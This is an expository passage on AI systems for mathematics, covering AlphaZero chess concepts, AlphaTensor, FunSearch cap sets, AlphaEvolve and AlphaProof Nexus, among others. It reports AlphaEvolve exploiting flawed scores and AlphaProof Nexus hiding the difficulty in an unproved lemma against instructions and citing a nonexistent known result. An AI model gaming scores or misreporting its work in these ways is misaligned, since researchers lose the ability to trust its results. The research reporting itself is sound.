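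One puzzle shows what the players were learning. The grandmaster put a bishop on a natural square. AlphaZero first put it two squares further along the same diagonal, where a pawn could chase it away, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. This detour, which looks like a waste of time, tempts the pawn forward and weakens the opponent's king. In one line, White can then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and come out ahead, a sacrifice that loses if the pawn has not advanced. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept at first and two of them afterwards.

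Schut and colleagues note that players had long used bishops to provoke weak pawn moves. Using the idea to prepare a queen sacrifice for a long-term advantage may be new. They say that AlphaZero's concepts often combine familiar ones in ways that go against usual human principles. So even knowledge that a program reached without any human games can be a recombination of ideas that people already had.

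### A move without a reason

Nextgov's *The AI That Has Nothing to Learn From Humans* (2017) reported that professional Go players were copying some of AlphaGo's openings, although nobody fully understood why those openings led to victory and the players weren't yet winning consistently with them. This suggests that learning that a move is strong, without learning why, adds a fact about the game but not yet an understanding of it. Players need to know why a move works to tell whether it would still work if one stone were somewhere else, and knowing why is often enough.

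Endgame tables are the clearest support for this view. They now cover every chess position with up to seven pieces, and one of the wins in them takes 549 moves. The table gives a correct move at every step but no reason for it, so a player could follow it to checkmate without getting better at chess.

AlphaZero's evaluations are less certain than such a table's, because a network's estimate is not a proof, and AlphaGo did lose a game to Lee Sedol. But they are also more general, because the network can evaluate positions it was not trained on. Schut and colleagues' test depends on that generality. The grandmasters had to find the right moves in new positions, so memorising the earlier solutions would not have been enough.

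Still, the researchers did not explain the concepts to the grandmasters in words. The grandmasters saw moves and calculations and had to work out the principle themselves, as chess students often do. The researchers could relate the bishop concept to some human ones, such as gaining space, but could not state it as a rule. Sometimes the grandmasters learned a concept only partly. In the final round, they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose a different one.

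## Searching for programs with a numerical score: FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

Some mathematical problems, like board games, have a rule for judging the result. Each solution gets a score that anyone can compute and that mathematicians want to make as large or as small as possible. In 2022 DeepMind used such a score in AlphaTensor, which applies AlphaZero's method to finding ways to multiply matrices in fewer steps.

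### Matrix multiplication as a game

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. Multiplying two 2 × 2 matrices by the standard method takes eight multiplications of one number by another, plus some additions. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. His method also works when the entries are themselves matrices. A 4 × 4 matrix can be treated as a 2 × 2 matrix of 2 × 2 blocks, so using Strassen's method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 8 × 8 = 64.

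AlphaTensor plays a single-player game. The starting position is a three-dimensional table of zeros and ones that records which products belong in each entry of the answer. Each move subtracts a pattern that a single multiplication can produce, and the game ends when only zeros are left, so a game of 49 moves gives a method with 49 multiplications. According to *Fast Matrix Multiplication Without Tears* (2023), DeepMind trained the program for a week on 64 of Google's own chips.

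In arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0, AlphaTensor found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices with 47 multiplications. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes this as the first improvement on the 49 required by Strassen's method. The program also found more than 14,000 essentially different methods that use 49. When the developers rewarded it for speed on a particular chip instead, it found methods suited to that chip.

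AlphaTensor had reduced the number of multiplications for 5 × 5 matrices modulo 2 from 98 to 96. In the same month, Kauers and Moosbauer (2022), in *The FBHHRBNRSSSHK-Algorithm for Multiplication in Z₂⁵ˣ⁵*, reduced it to 95. They used a conventional search, with no neural network, that makes small changes to a correct method, keeping it correct, until one of the multiplications becomes unnecessary. For 5 × 5 matrices they started from AlphaTensor's own method, so the record was partly AlphaTensor's work. But for 4 × 4 matrices they started from the standard method with 64 multiplications and reached a different method with 47. Conventional search could evidently have found a method that good, though apparently nobody had done so before AlphaTensor showed that 47 was possible. Researchers kept searching this way, and *Exploiting the Structure in Tensor Decompositions for Matrix Multiplication*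 (2026) cites several such papers from 2025.

### Cap sets

DeepMind's next system, FunSearch, used a language model. Its best-known results concern cap sets, which are easy to define.

A point in dimension n is a string of n digits, each 0, 1 or 2. Three different points form a line if, in every position, their digits are all the same or all different. A cap set is a set of points that contains no line. Players of the card game SET look for lines in dimension 4, where each of the 81 cards is a point.

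Dimension 2 has only nine points. The points 00, 01, 10 and 11 form a cap set, and adding any other point would complete a line:

- 02 completes a line with 00 and 01.
- 12 completes a line with 10 and 11.
- 20 completes a line with 00 and 10.
- 21 completes a line with 01 and 11.
- 22 completes a line with 00 and 11.

This doesn't yet prove that four is the maximum, because some other set might have five points. Suppose one did. Each of its points lies on four lines, and each line has room for only one more member of the set. The other four members must occupy one line each, so every line that touches the set contains exactly two of its points. The grid splits into three parallel lines according to the first digit. Each contains either no points of the set or two, so the total is even and cannot be five.

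Finding a cap set shows that the maximum is at least that set's size, but an upper limit needs a proof. Mathematicians know the exact maximum only up to dimension 6, where it is 112. Dimension 8 has 6,561 points, and Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, estimate the size of its search space at around 3^1600.

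Mathematicians are more interested in how fast the maximum grows. If c_n is the size of the largest cap set in dimension n, the growth rate C is the limit of c_n^(1/n) as n increases. C is at least 2, because the points whose digits are all 0 or 1 form a cap set of size 2^n, and at most 3, because there are only 3^n points. In 2017 Jordan Ellenberg and Dion Gijswijt published a proof that C is at most 2.756.

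### How FunSearch works

Google DeepMind announced FunSearch in December 2023, with Ellenberg as one of the collaborators. Romera-Paredes and colleagues wrote a short program, which they call the skeleton, that builds a cap set in three steps:

1. Give every point a number, using a function called *priority*.
2. Sort the points from the highest number to the lowest.
3. Go down the list and add each point, unless it would complete a line with two points already in the set.

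The score is the number of points in the finished set. The skeleton never changes, and FunSearch searches only for a better priority function. The right function could produce any cap set by giving high numbers to the set's members and low numbers to all other points.

The first priority function gives every point a priority of zero, so the program considers the points in numerical order. In dimension 2, it takes 00 and 01, skips 02, takes 10 and 11, and rejects the rest. In every dimension, it selects the 2^n points whose digits are all 0 or 1. That gives 8 points in dimension 3, where the maximum is 9, and 256 in dimension 8.

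To find a better priority function, FunSearch picks two earlier ones, usually with good scores, and puts them in a prompt with the weaker one first. The prompt ends with the opening lines of a third function, and comments describe the second and third functions as improved versions of the one before. The language model writes the rest of the third function. FunSearch then runs it, discards it if it crashes or takes too long, and otherwise stores it with its score. The researchers used Codey, a Google model trained on computer code, without training it further, and took about a million samples from it to get their results.

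FunSearch keeps the surviving functions in separate populations called islands. To choose a function for the prompt, it picks an island at random, groups the island's functions by score, and chooses a group with score s with probability proportional to e^(s/T), where T is an adjustable constant. If T is 5, a group that scores ten points higher than another is e², or about seven, times as likely to be chosen. Within the group, FunSearch favours shorter functions. Unlike AlphaZero's selection rule, this one doesn't count how often the search has tried each candidate, so variety has to come from other sources, including the islands. Every four hours, FunSearch erases the worse half of the islands and restarts each from the best function on one of the others.

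### What FunSearch found

FunSearch matched the size of the largest known cap sets in dimensions 3 to 7. In dimension 8 it found one with 512 points, beating the previous record of 496, though only 4 of 140 runs reached that size. The model cannot have retrieved this set, because nobody knew it, and anyone can check the 512 points without the disclosures that Mossel demands.

The researchers could read the output, a program about thirty lines long. It changed a point's priority when certain digits matched those in mirror-image positions. This helped the researchers rewrite the set as four groups of 128 points, each with a simple description, and they noticed that the set strongly resembled the best cap set in dimension 6. Ellenberg said of the programs, "When I study them, I learn something" (quoted in Fawzi and Romera Paredes, 2023, *FunSearch*).

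The 512-point cap set did not improve the lower bound on the growth rate, since 512^(1/8) is only about 2.181 and the best bound was already 2.2180. To raise it, the researchers used FunSearch to look for *admissible sets*, which describe how to combine small cap sets into very large ones. Each member is a string of 0s, 1s and 2s. In one type, every string has twelve digits, seven of them non-zero, and no two strings may have their non-zero digits in the same seven positions. A complete set has 792 members, one for each way to choose seven positions out of twelve. A further condition on every group of three members makes complete sets hard to find. FunSearch found one, which raised the lower bound to 2.2184.

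Ellenberg then noticed that the program treated the twelve positions as four groups of three. Rotating the three positions within any group left the set unchanged, a symmetry nobody had recognised before. The researchers restricted FunSearch to symmetric sets. This left far fewer candidates, so they could search for much larger sets.

| Lower bound on the growth rate | Source |
|---|---|
| 2.2101 | Calderbank and Fishburn, 1994 |
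| 2.2173 | Edel, 2004 |
| 2.2180 | Tyrrell, 2022 |
| 2.2184 | FunSearch, 2023 |
| 2.2194 | FunSearch, symmetric sets only |
| 2.2202 | FunSearch, larger symmetric sets |

This was the largest improvement in twenty years, but a large gap remains between the lower and upper bounds. If we simply raise each rate to the hundredth power, moving from 2.2180 to 2.2202 makes the cap sets in dimension 100 about 10% larger. The upper bound of 2.756 would allow sets more than two billion times larger still.

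Conventional search did worse on this problem than it had on matrix multiplication. The researchers ran 1,024 copies of a leading general-purpose solver for at least 50 hours each, but none found the complete set of 792, even with extra restrictions that a mathematician had devised for the problem.

### What the language model contributed

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, thought the excitement was unwarranted. In *Using a large language model to generate program mutations* (Davis, 2024), he argues that the model is never told what problem it is working on or what its output is for. It sees two functions and writes another in the same style, a million times. He concludes that anything it learned about cap sets in training is irrelevant, and that the results are not evidence about its mathematical knowledge or reasoning. He adds that even an AI with superhuman mathematical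 ability could not use that ability in the model's place, because it would not be told that the problem was about cap sets.

This is slightly overstated. The researchers' example prompt begins "Finds large cap sets" and includes a comment that the function decides which points to add. But the prompt doesn't define a cap set or show the greedy program, and the researchers believed that the model made little use of the context. FunSearch also did no better with larger models, as we would expect from Davis's thought experiment.

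Romera-Paredes and colleagues tested whether FunSearch needed a language model by replacing it with hand-made random changes, such as inserting or deleting an arithmetic operation or swapping a variable. They left the rest of the system unchanged. The task was to find a complete symmetric admissible set with 3,003 members. With the language model, Codey, two of five runs succeeded, each within 2.5 million programs. With the hand-made changes, every run fell at least 240 members short, even after more than 50 million programs. The researchers had tuned these changes while looking at some of FunSearch's best programs, but they kept finding operations they had forgotten to include.

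Davis obtained exact figures for the best run with Codey from one of the researchers:

| Calls to the language model | Members missing from the complete set |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,161 |
| 840 | 468 |
| 88,548 | 75 |
| 1,732,100 | 0 |

The first 840 calls gained 693 members, and the last 75 members took more than 1.6 million calls. The hand-made changes needed over a million programs to get within 800. Davis calls the early speed astonishing. Only the source of the changes differed, so the model must have caused the difference, most likely because it had learned from its training data what useful code looks like. That knowledge was more about programming than about cap sets.

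The rest of the system mattered too. In five runs each, the versions without the skeleton, without evolution or with only one island never found the complete set. The hand-made changes did better than the researchers expected. With so few runs on a single problem, the experiment can't measure precisely how much each part contributed.

Davis gives Ellenberg "99.99%" of the credit for his exchange with the program. Ellenberg deserves most of the credit, because he recognised the symmetry and saw how to use it, but FunSearch contributed by finding an unusual set. Fewer than 1% of the complete sets with 792 members are symmetric, yet all three of the runs that found a complete set found a symmetric one. If the search had picked complete sets at random, the chance of getting three symmetric ones would have been less than one in a million. The method favoured symmetry, probably because short programs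 written in a human style tend to treat positions alike.

### AlphaEvolve

Davis quotes Romera-Paredes as saying that AlphaTensor was "great at matrix multiplication, but basically nothing else". FunSearch was more general, and AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, is more general again. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, compare the two:

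| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| The model rewrites | one function of up to 10–20 lines | a whole file, up to hundreds of lines |
| The prompt contains | only previous solutions | previous solutions, detailed context and feedback |
| Model calls | millions | thousands |
| Effect of a stronger model | no benefit | better results |
| Time to score a candidate | up to 20 minutes on one processor | hours on many processors |

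AlphaEvolve's prompts normally explain the problem and can include an expert's advice, so Davis's main objection no longer applies. His thought experiment now leads to the opposite conclusion, since a model that knows more mathematics can use that knowledge.

A call to a language model takes far more computation than testing a typical candidate, so AlphaEvolve usually asks the model for a program that searches for an object instead of one that builds it directly. The system gives the program a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve the best object found so far, and scores it by the quality of what it finds. One call can lead to millions of candidates being tested. Early in a run the best programs tend to explore widely, and later ones make fine adjustments. People often can't interpret these search programs, but they can still study the objects the programs find.

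In "generalizer mode", AlphaEvolve looks for a program that works for every size of a problem and scores it on a range of sizes. One problem concerns arithmetic modulo a prime p, in which a three-dimensional space has p³ points. A Kakeya set is a set of these points that contains a line in every direction, and mathematicians want to find the smallest one. For every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, AlphaEvolve found a Kakeya set with (2p³ + 7p² − 1)/8 points, which is 53 of the 125 points when p is 5. Deep Think, another Google system, wrote a proof that the formula is right, and AlphaProof turned it into a Lean proof. The improvement was small, since the two largest terms in the formula were already known. In dimension 4 the proof was too hard for AlphaProof, and the researchers checked it by hand.

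### Sixty-seven problems

Georgiev, Terence Tao and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and reported failures as well as successes. Preparing a problem usually took at most a few hours. In most cases the system matched the best known answer, and in several it improved on it.

| Problem | Best known | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size, in dimension 11 | 592 | 593 |
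| Side of a cube that holds 11 cubes of side 1 (smaller is better) | 2.9121 | 2.8945 |
| Difference bases, a problem about sets whose differences cover a range of numbers (smaller is better) | 2.6571 | 2.6390, after the researchers supplied existing code |
| Longest sequence of +1s and −1s whose evenly spaced sums stay between −2 and 2 | 1,160 | 200, or 380 with a hint |

Hints made a large difference. On a problem related to Kakeya sets, AlphaEvolve at first fell well short of a known construction. After the researchers told it how small a set was possible, but not how to build one, it found several sets of about that size. It also did better when an expert in the problem wrote the prompt. The study therefore doesn't measure what AlphaEvolve can do without human help.

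The system also relied on retrieval. For some classical inequalities whose extreme case has long been known to be a bell-shaped curve, AlphaEvolve proposed such a curve immediately or within two rounds. Georgiev and colleagues take this as a sign that the model recognised the inequality. The model didn't seem to recognise another known inequality, which they had rewritten in a less familiar form. Search alone reached a constant of only 1.5080 for that inequality, while the best possible is about 1.5675.

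A new record may also be easy to beat. One problem is to find how much faster the number of differences between whole numbers can grow than the number of sums. AlphaEvolve raised the best known lower bound on the exponent from 1.1447 to 1.1584 with a set of 54,265 numbers. Other mathematicians soon reached 1.1731 with methods closer to the original one. AlphaEvolve also set a record for packing eleven hexagons into a larger one, but its arrangement wasn't fully symmetric, and a person improved it.

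Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve is good at finding constructions "already within reach of current mathematics" that nobody had had the time to find. They doubt it is the right tool for problems that need a deep new insight. Most of the successes are therefore recombinations that nobody had carried out before.

### Exploiting the score

AlphaEvolve tries to raise the score, whether or not the score measures what the researchers want. On the first problem they tried, the score depended on an integral, which a computer can only estimate. AlphaEvolve learned to propose wildly irregular functions for which errors in the estimate produced impossibly high scores. The researchers later avoided this on similar problems by allowing only functions made of equal-width steps.

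The scoring for the problem of triangles in networks contained a subtler mistake. For each possible share of pairs of points that are connected, mathematicians know the smallest possible share of triples that form triangles. On a graph, these minimum values form a curve with sections that bulge upwards. The researchers asked AlphaEvolve for 100 networks, plotted each as a point on the graph, joined neighbouring points with straight lines, and rewarded a small area underneath. Every network was genuine, but a straight line across a bulge passes below the true curve, through combinations that no network can have. AlphaEvolve placed its points to cut off as much of the bulges as possible and scored better than the correct answer. After the researchers replaced the lines with ones that never pass below the curve, the system converged on the right answer.

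They caught the error because they already knew the answer and could see that the score was too good. On an open problem, a surprisingly good score could be a mistake or a discovery. The same study includes a case where it was a discovery. The researchers thought they knew exactly which pairs of constants make a certain inequality about polynomials true, and they asked AlphaEvolve to confirm it. The results suggested that more pairs would work. The researchers examined the polynomials it had used and found that they had overlooked a condition in the problem. They proposed two new inequalities, which another mathematician later proved.

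Exploits do not affect the cap set with 512 points, because a program can check every triple exactly. But a search can exploit a score that is only approximate, such as one that tests a condition at a thousand points instead of everywhere. Georgiev and colleagues sometimes used a fast, rough score for the search and a slower, exact one to check the results. This is safer, but even an exact check can't correct a wrongly stated problem.

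### What a score can reward

Some scores are too coarse to guide a search. One of the 67 problems is whether seven infinitely long cylinders of equal width can all touch one another. Counting the touching pairs would give a near miss the same score as an arrangement that is far off. The researchers instead scored how far each pair was from touching, and AlphaEvolve found a nearly exact arrangement in two hours. With eight cylinders it could not get close, which suggests that seven is the maximum but does not prove it. In 2023, Romera-Paredes and colleagues excluded theorem proving from FunSearch's scope because they similarly saw no way to give an unfinished proof a useful score.

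A good score also can't show that nothing better exists. When Georgiev and colleagues tried Erdős problem 848, AlphaEvolve easily found a set of the size that Erdős expected to be the largest, and nothing better. More searching could not have established what Sawhney and Sellke proved with GPT-5's help.

A program can also score well at the sizes tested but do worse at larger ones. Testing more sizes reduces this risk but cannot remove it. In a problem about sums and products modulo a prime, AlphaEvolve seemed to beat the best known rate for primes around a billion. The researchers examined the construction and concluded that the advantage came from the modest size of the sets and would disappear for much larger primes.

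The score also does not measure how much people can learn from a result. Every complete admissible set with 792 members gets the same score, whether or not it is symmetric. FunSearch favors short programs, which probably made symmetric sets more likely, but Ellenberg had to read the program to see that the symmetry was worth pursuing.

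## Searching for proofs with a checker, and where the comparison with games fails

FunSearch's developers left out theorem proving because they saw no way to score an unfinished proof. An unfinished game of Go has no score either, but AlphaGo learned to estimate who would win. AlphaProof, also from Google DeepMind, applies the same idea to proofs in Lean, whose checker determines whether a proof is complete as definitively as the rules of Go determine who has won.

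### A proof as a one-player game

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) treats proving a theorem in Lean as a game. A position consists of the available facts and remaining goals that Lean displays partway through a proof. A move is a *tactic*, a short command that changes the goals. The player wins when no goals are left and Lean's kernel accepts the finished proof.

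Take the statement that for any two claims P and Q, if "P and Q" is true, then "Q and P" is true. Lean accepts this proof:

| Move | Effect | Goals left |
|---|---|---|
| intro P Q h | assumes "P and Q" and names the assumption h | "Q and P" |
| constructor | splits the goal in two | Q, and separately P |
| exact h.2 | uses the second half of h | P |
| exact h.1 | uses the first half of h | none |

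AlphaProof subtracts a point for each move, so shorter proofs score higher. When a goal splits, it counts only the longest branch, so this proof scores −3 although it has four moves. This scoring favors splitting a goal into parts of similar difficulty.

The search chooses moves by nearly the same rule as AlphaGo's. There is no opponent, but splitting a goal into parts has a similar effect. Just as a chess move is only as good as the position after the opponent's best reply, a split is only as good as its hardest part, so the search favours the part that looks hardest.

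The moves in a proof search are less like a game's, because a tactic can contain any formula, while Go allows only about 250 moves at each turn. In Euclid's proof that the primes never run out, the goal is to find a prime at least as large as a given number n. The key tactic introduces the smallest prime factor of n! + 1, where n! is the product of all whole numbers up to n. Every number from 2 to n divides n!, so dividing n! + 1 by any of them leaves a remainder of 1, and the new prime must be larger than n. The formula n! + 1 appears nowhere in the position before this tactic. AlphaProof can't list every possible tactic, so it samples some from its network, drops those that Lean rejects, and samples more at positions the search keeps returning to.

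### How AlphaProof practised

AlphaProof's developers first trained it to predict about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, and then to imitate about 300,000 steps from human proofs in Mathlib. AlphaGo Zero, in contrast, started from an untrained network.

Next, the program needed many statements to practise on, because each proof starts from a different statement, whereas every game of Go starts from the same empty board. The team collected about a million problems in ordinary language and used a Gemini language model to translate them into Lean, usually in many versions, which produced about 80 million statements. On 50 olympiad problems, the translator got 60% right at the first attempt. Mistranslated problems were still usable as exercises, because they were precise statements that the program could try to prove or disprove.

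A scheduling program chose at random whether AlphaProof would try to prove or disprove each statement. It favoured statements that AlphaProof had settled on some tries but not others, and gave more computing time to those AlphaProof had recently failed to settle. The network then learned from the steps in its own successful proofs and disproofs, with one human example for every nine of its own. It learned nothing from failed attempts. The translation took the equivalent of about 100,000 days on a single Google chip, and the practice about 80,000.

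For a hard problem, AlphaProof can also practise on the spot. A Gemini model writes hundreds of thousands of variants of the problem, including simpler cases, generalisations and possible lemmas, and AlphaProof trains on them while it keeps trying the original. Hubert and colleagues measured the effect on problems from the Putnam competition, an American contest for undergraduates:

| Method | Computing per problem, on one chip | Problems solved |
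|---|---|---|
| Search only | 2 minutes | 27.9% |
| Search only | 12 hours | 39.4% |
| Practice on variants | 50 days | 45.5% |
| Practice on variants | 500 days | 56.1% |

In July 2024 the team tried AlphaProof on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Experts translated the five problems outside geometry into Lean by hand. Some ask for an answer as well as a proof, so a Gemini model guessed hundreds of answers, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones. It then proved three of the five, after two or three days of practice on each, including the hardest problem of the competition, which only five contestants solved. It failed on both combinatorics problems. A separate program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, which brought the total to 28 points out of 42. The threshold for a gold medal was 29, which 58 of the 609 contestants reached (Google DeepMind,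 2024).

A year later, Liu recounts, language models from OpenAI and Google each scored 35 at the next olympiad with proofs in ordinary language.

### AlphaProof Nexus

AlphaProof's network proposes one step at a time. By 2026 general language models could write whole Lean proofs, and Google DeepMind built a new system, AlphaProof Nexus, around one of these models. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes the system. Zhang (2026) reports in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily* that *Science* published the work in October, with a commentary arguing that the age of AI for research mathematics had arrived.

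The user supplies a theorem in Lean with "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing step, in place of its proof. The proof is finished only when no "sorry" remains. In the basic version of the system, the Gemini 3.1 Pro model writes a draft, Lean checks it, and any error messages go into the model's input for the next try. If a session ends without a proof, the model adds a note about what it has learned, and a new session starts from that draft.

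The full version also lets the model send a missing step to AlphaProof, and ten copies of the model share a database of unfinished drafts. A cheaper Gemini model compares these drafts for plausibility, clarity and novelty, and the system converts the comparisons into Elo ratings that help it choose which drafts to develop. The ratings give unfinished proofs the graded score that FunSearch's developers could not find, though they are based only on a language model's judgments.

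Erdős problem 125 shows what the full version can do. It concerns the sums of two numbers, one that needs only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 (0, 1, 3, 4, 9, 10 and so on) and one that needs only 0 and 1 in base 4 (0, 1, 4, 5, 16, 17 and so on). The question, open since 1996, was whether these sums make up at least some fixed positive share of the whole numbers, however far one counts.

In one draft, the model assumed that the answer was yes. In another, it answered no and split the proof into lemmas. AlphaProof proved the easier lemmas but not the central one, so the model split that into smaller pieces, all of which AlphaProof proved. The proof depends on powers of 3 and 4 that nearly coincide, such as 3^5 = 243 and 4^4 = 256. The largest number below 243 on the first list is 121, and the largest below 256 on the second is 85. Their sum is 206, and any sum that uses a larger number is at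 least 243, so no sum lies between 207 and 242. The proof repeats this thinning with closer and closer pairs of powers, which brings the share of numbers up to N that are sums as close to zero as one likes for some values of N.

The team ran the full version on 353 Erdős problems that already had Lean statements, with up to 3,000 sessions per problem. It solved nine, at a few hundred dollars each. Two of them, both parts of problem 12, dated from 1970. The price excludes spending on the 344 problems it did not solve, so it is the cost of solving a problem already known to be solvable.

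The researchers then ran simpler versions on the same nine problems. The basic version solved all of them. The full version was two to five times cheaper on problems 125 and 138, but cost about twice as much on most of the others. AlphaProof's own tree search, without the language model, solved none, and neither did the basic version with smaller Gemini models. The test included only problems the full version had solved, so it can't show whether the basic version would have solved any that the full one missed. Checking can also be a bottleneck. *h1* (2026) reports that a later prover solved five of the six problems in a comparison, but that all its attempts at the sixth, problem 125, ran into Lean's time limits.

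Many failures looked like near misses. The model often moved the whole difficulty into one lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words, then left that lemma unproved by marking it "sorry". It kept doing this even when told not to. Elsewhere it left a lemma unproved, saying it was a known result, but the researchers found that the literature contained no such result. A human reader might miss either gap in a long proof, but Lean accepts neither as a finished proof.

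### One model writes and another criticises

Lean can check only what somebody has written in Lean, and AlphaProof Nexus did best in subjects that Mathlib covers well, such as combinatorics and number theory. Other systems, such as Aletheia, the agent that tried 700 Erdős problems, write proofs in ordinary language and use a second model as the critic.

*Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (Ju, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes another, called Rethlas. One agent writes the proof, following written advice based on mathematicians' habits, such as working through small examples, looking for counterexamples and splitting the problem into subgoals. It can also search a database of millions of published theorems, but, Liu adds, only in every second round, so that it doesn't depend entirely on the literature. The other agent acts as a referee. It sees the draft and its references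 but not the first agent's reasoning, because that might bias it towards the conclusion. It returns a list of errors and gaps, and the first agent revises the proof until the list is empty.

Rethlas solved a problem in commutative algebra that D. D. Anderson had posed in 2014, after its search found an older theorem by Jensen that supplied a key step. A companion system, Archon, then formalized the proof in Lean, filling gaps in both the proof and the papers it cited. GPT-5.5 Pro gave a wrong proof for a question about algebraic groups that had apparently never appeared in a publication, but Rethlas, running on GPT-5.5, proved the result in 44 minutes.

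That second proof still had a flaw, which the referee agent missed. The proof needed a theorem from a copyrighted book. Rethlas must quote in full any theorem it cites, so the agent instead cited a survey on one author's website, which left out the part of the theorem that the proof needed. The theorem is true and citing the book would fix the proof, but the referee agent could also miss a more serious mistake.

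OSVerify, a system that Liu helped to develop, is designed to make the referee stricter. One agent goes through the proof piece by piece and proposes errors. A second checks each proposed error separately and decides whether it is real and how serious it is. The developers tested the system with deliberately weak models and measured how many wrong proofs it caught while rejecting at most 5% of correct ones.

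| Referee | Wrong Putnam proofs rejected | Wrong First Proof solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One model's verdict | 0% | 0% |
| Vote of 16 verdicts | 38.4% | 35.9% |
| OSVerify | 70.4% | 58.0% |
| OSVerify with extra training | 89.6% | 62.3% |

The zeros mean that a single model could meet the limit only by accepting everything. With stronger models, OSVerify found a mistake that OpenAI's own checks had missed in each of eleven of the company's preprints. Experts confirmed the mistakes, though the main conclusions still held after revision. OSVerify also found an error in a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, which is about elliptic curves, after twelve rounds of checking by other AI systems had found none.

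These results are impressive, but they also show that a clean report from the earlier referees was weak evidence that a proof was correct. Even the best version in the table accepted 38% of the wrong First Proof solutions. If a system kept submitting wrong proofs to such a referee, and each had an independent 38% chance of passing, at least one of the first ten would pass 99% of the time. Real drafts are not independent, but a generator that revises until its critic finds no errors may end up with errors the critic can't detect, much as AlphaEvolve found the weak points in its scoring. Bugs aside, Lean rejects every attempted proof of a false statement, however many a system submits.

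Errors also accumulate over a long argument. Danus, a successor to Rethlas, divides a problem among several agents and stores each step that its referee accepts. In one run on matroids, which are abstract models of dependence, its final proof used 499 of these steps. If each step had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, independently of the rest, there would be only about a 61% chance that all 499 were right.

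Ordinary language also has advantages, since it covers subjects that Mathlib doesn't and mathematicians can read the result. Archon suggests finding the proof in prose and then having Lean check it.

### Where research differs from a game

Liu thinks that comparing mathematics with chess works fairly well for competitions, which have a fixed syllabus, a guaranteed solution to every problem and a large archive of past ones. Research fits less well:

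| | Chess or Go | Mathematical research |
|---|---|---|
| Moves | the rules fix them | any formula, construction or new definition |
| Outcome | every game ends in a result | a statement may have no proof and no disproof |
| Length | a chess game has about 80 moves | a proof may run to hundreds of pages |
| Feedback | each game has a known result | often none until the proof is complete |
| Practice | an opponent improves along with the player | somebody must supply useful problems |

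He adds that a technique that works on one problem often fails on the next, and that papers record finished proofs but not the intuitions and failed attempts behind them.

The unlimited choice of moves has been less of an obstacle than one might expect. AlphaProof handles it by sampling moves, and a language model can write any formula.

The lack of a guaranteed outcome matters more. A program that loses at Go can still use the result to correct its estimates of who was ahead. A failed search for a proof doesn't show whether the statement is false, unprovable or just hard. AlphaProof Nexus left 344 Erdős problems unsettled after up to 3,000 sessions on each. In training, AlphaProof avoided much of this problem by trying to disprove statements as well as prove them, and by the end it had settled nearly all of its exercises. Famous conjectures are well known partly because people have been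 unable to prove or disprove them.

Feedback during the search can also mislead. A lemma that Lean accepts is proved, but it may not help prove the theorem. Danus proved 3,157 facts but needed only 499 of them. Pharos, which replaced it for use with stronger models, proved 273 facts while finding a new proof of a known theorem in algebraic geometry, and the final argument used four of them. In the drafts where AlphaProof Nexus proved every lemma except the one that mattered, it had closed most of the goals but made almost no progress.

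Some sceptics think the most important difference is that mathematics has no opponent. When a Go program plays itself, each improvement makes its opponent harder to beat, so the games keep producing patterns that will be useful later. In mathematics, the sceptics argue, training would have to produce the ideas that some future research problem will need, which amounts to doing the research in advance. They conclude that training by reward mostly makes a model better at using lines of thought it already picked up from human text. AlphaProof, the closest system so far to the "AlphaMath" that Lisa Carbone imagined, partly supports their view, since it started from human proofs and about a million human problems rather than from bare axioms.

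Practice on variants is a partial answer, because AlphaProof makes up its exercises after seeing the problem and so doesn't have to guess in advance which ideas it will need. AlphaProof solved the olympiad's hardest question this way, and the practice raised its score on the Putnam problems by about 17 percentage points. This evidence comes from competitions, though, where the relevant concepts are already in the library. Hubert and colleagues say research would also require building theories, which means adding new concepts to that library. The test on the nine Erdős problems used AlphaProof's tree search alone, so it doesn't show whether practice on variants would have helped.

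General models have also done well without copying AlphaZero's method. AlphaProof Nexus's basic version uses only a model, Lean's error messages and repeated attempts, with no search tree or ratings, and it solved all nine of the Erdős problems. *Eureka* (2026) describes a free proving service that uses DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a model that anyone can download, with no special training for the task. The service proved 670 of 672 Putnam problems in Lean. Solutions to Putnam problems are published, so the model may sometimes have needed only to translate an argument it had seen. The Erdős problems are better evidence because nobody had published solutions to them.

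These systems still search, since they make many attempts and keep the one that passes. But the mathematical literature and training by reward seem to give a language model much of what AlphaZero learned from self-play. So the differences between mathematics and games explain why AlphaZero's method didn't carry over unchanged, but they don't show that a machine can't do research.

The sceptics' narrower claim, that the systems reuse known lines of thought, fits the nine Erdős proofs fairly well. The first part of problem 12 asks for a large set in which no number divides the sum of two larger ones. The system built the set from widely separated blocks, using the ancient Chinese remainder theorem and known facts about sets without evenly spaced triples. Tsoukalas and colleagues say that their agents still can't solve most Erdős problems and are even further from solving problems that need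 a lot of new theory. Other systems have since solved harder problems, so that judgement fits AlphaProof Nexus in May 2026 better than the field as a whole.

### What the checker leaves open

A Lean proof establishes only the statement in the file, and people can easily write a statement that differs from the one they meant. Go doesn't have this problem, because its rules define the game people mean to play.

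Problem 57 on the mathematician Ben Green's well-known list of open problems is whether two particular families of functions are the same. AlphaProof Nexus settled the question for real-valued functions. Its proof was correct, but Green then explained that he had meant complex-valued functions. The system could not immediately prove that version. Numerical experiments suggested a counterexample, and the system proved in Lean that it works.

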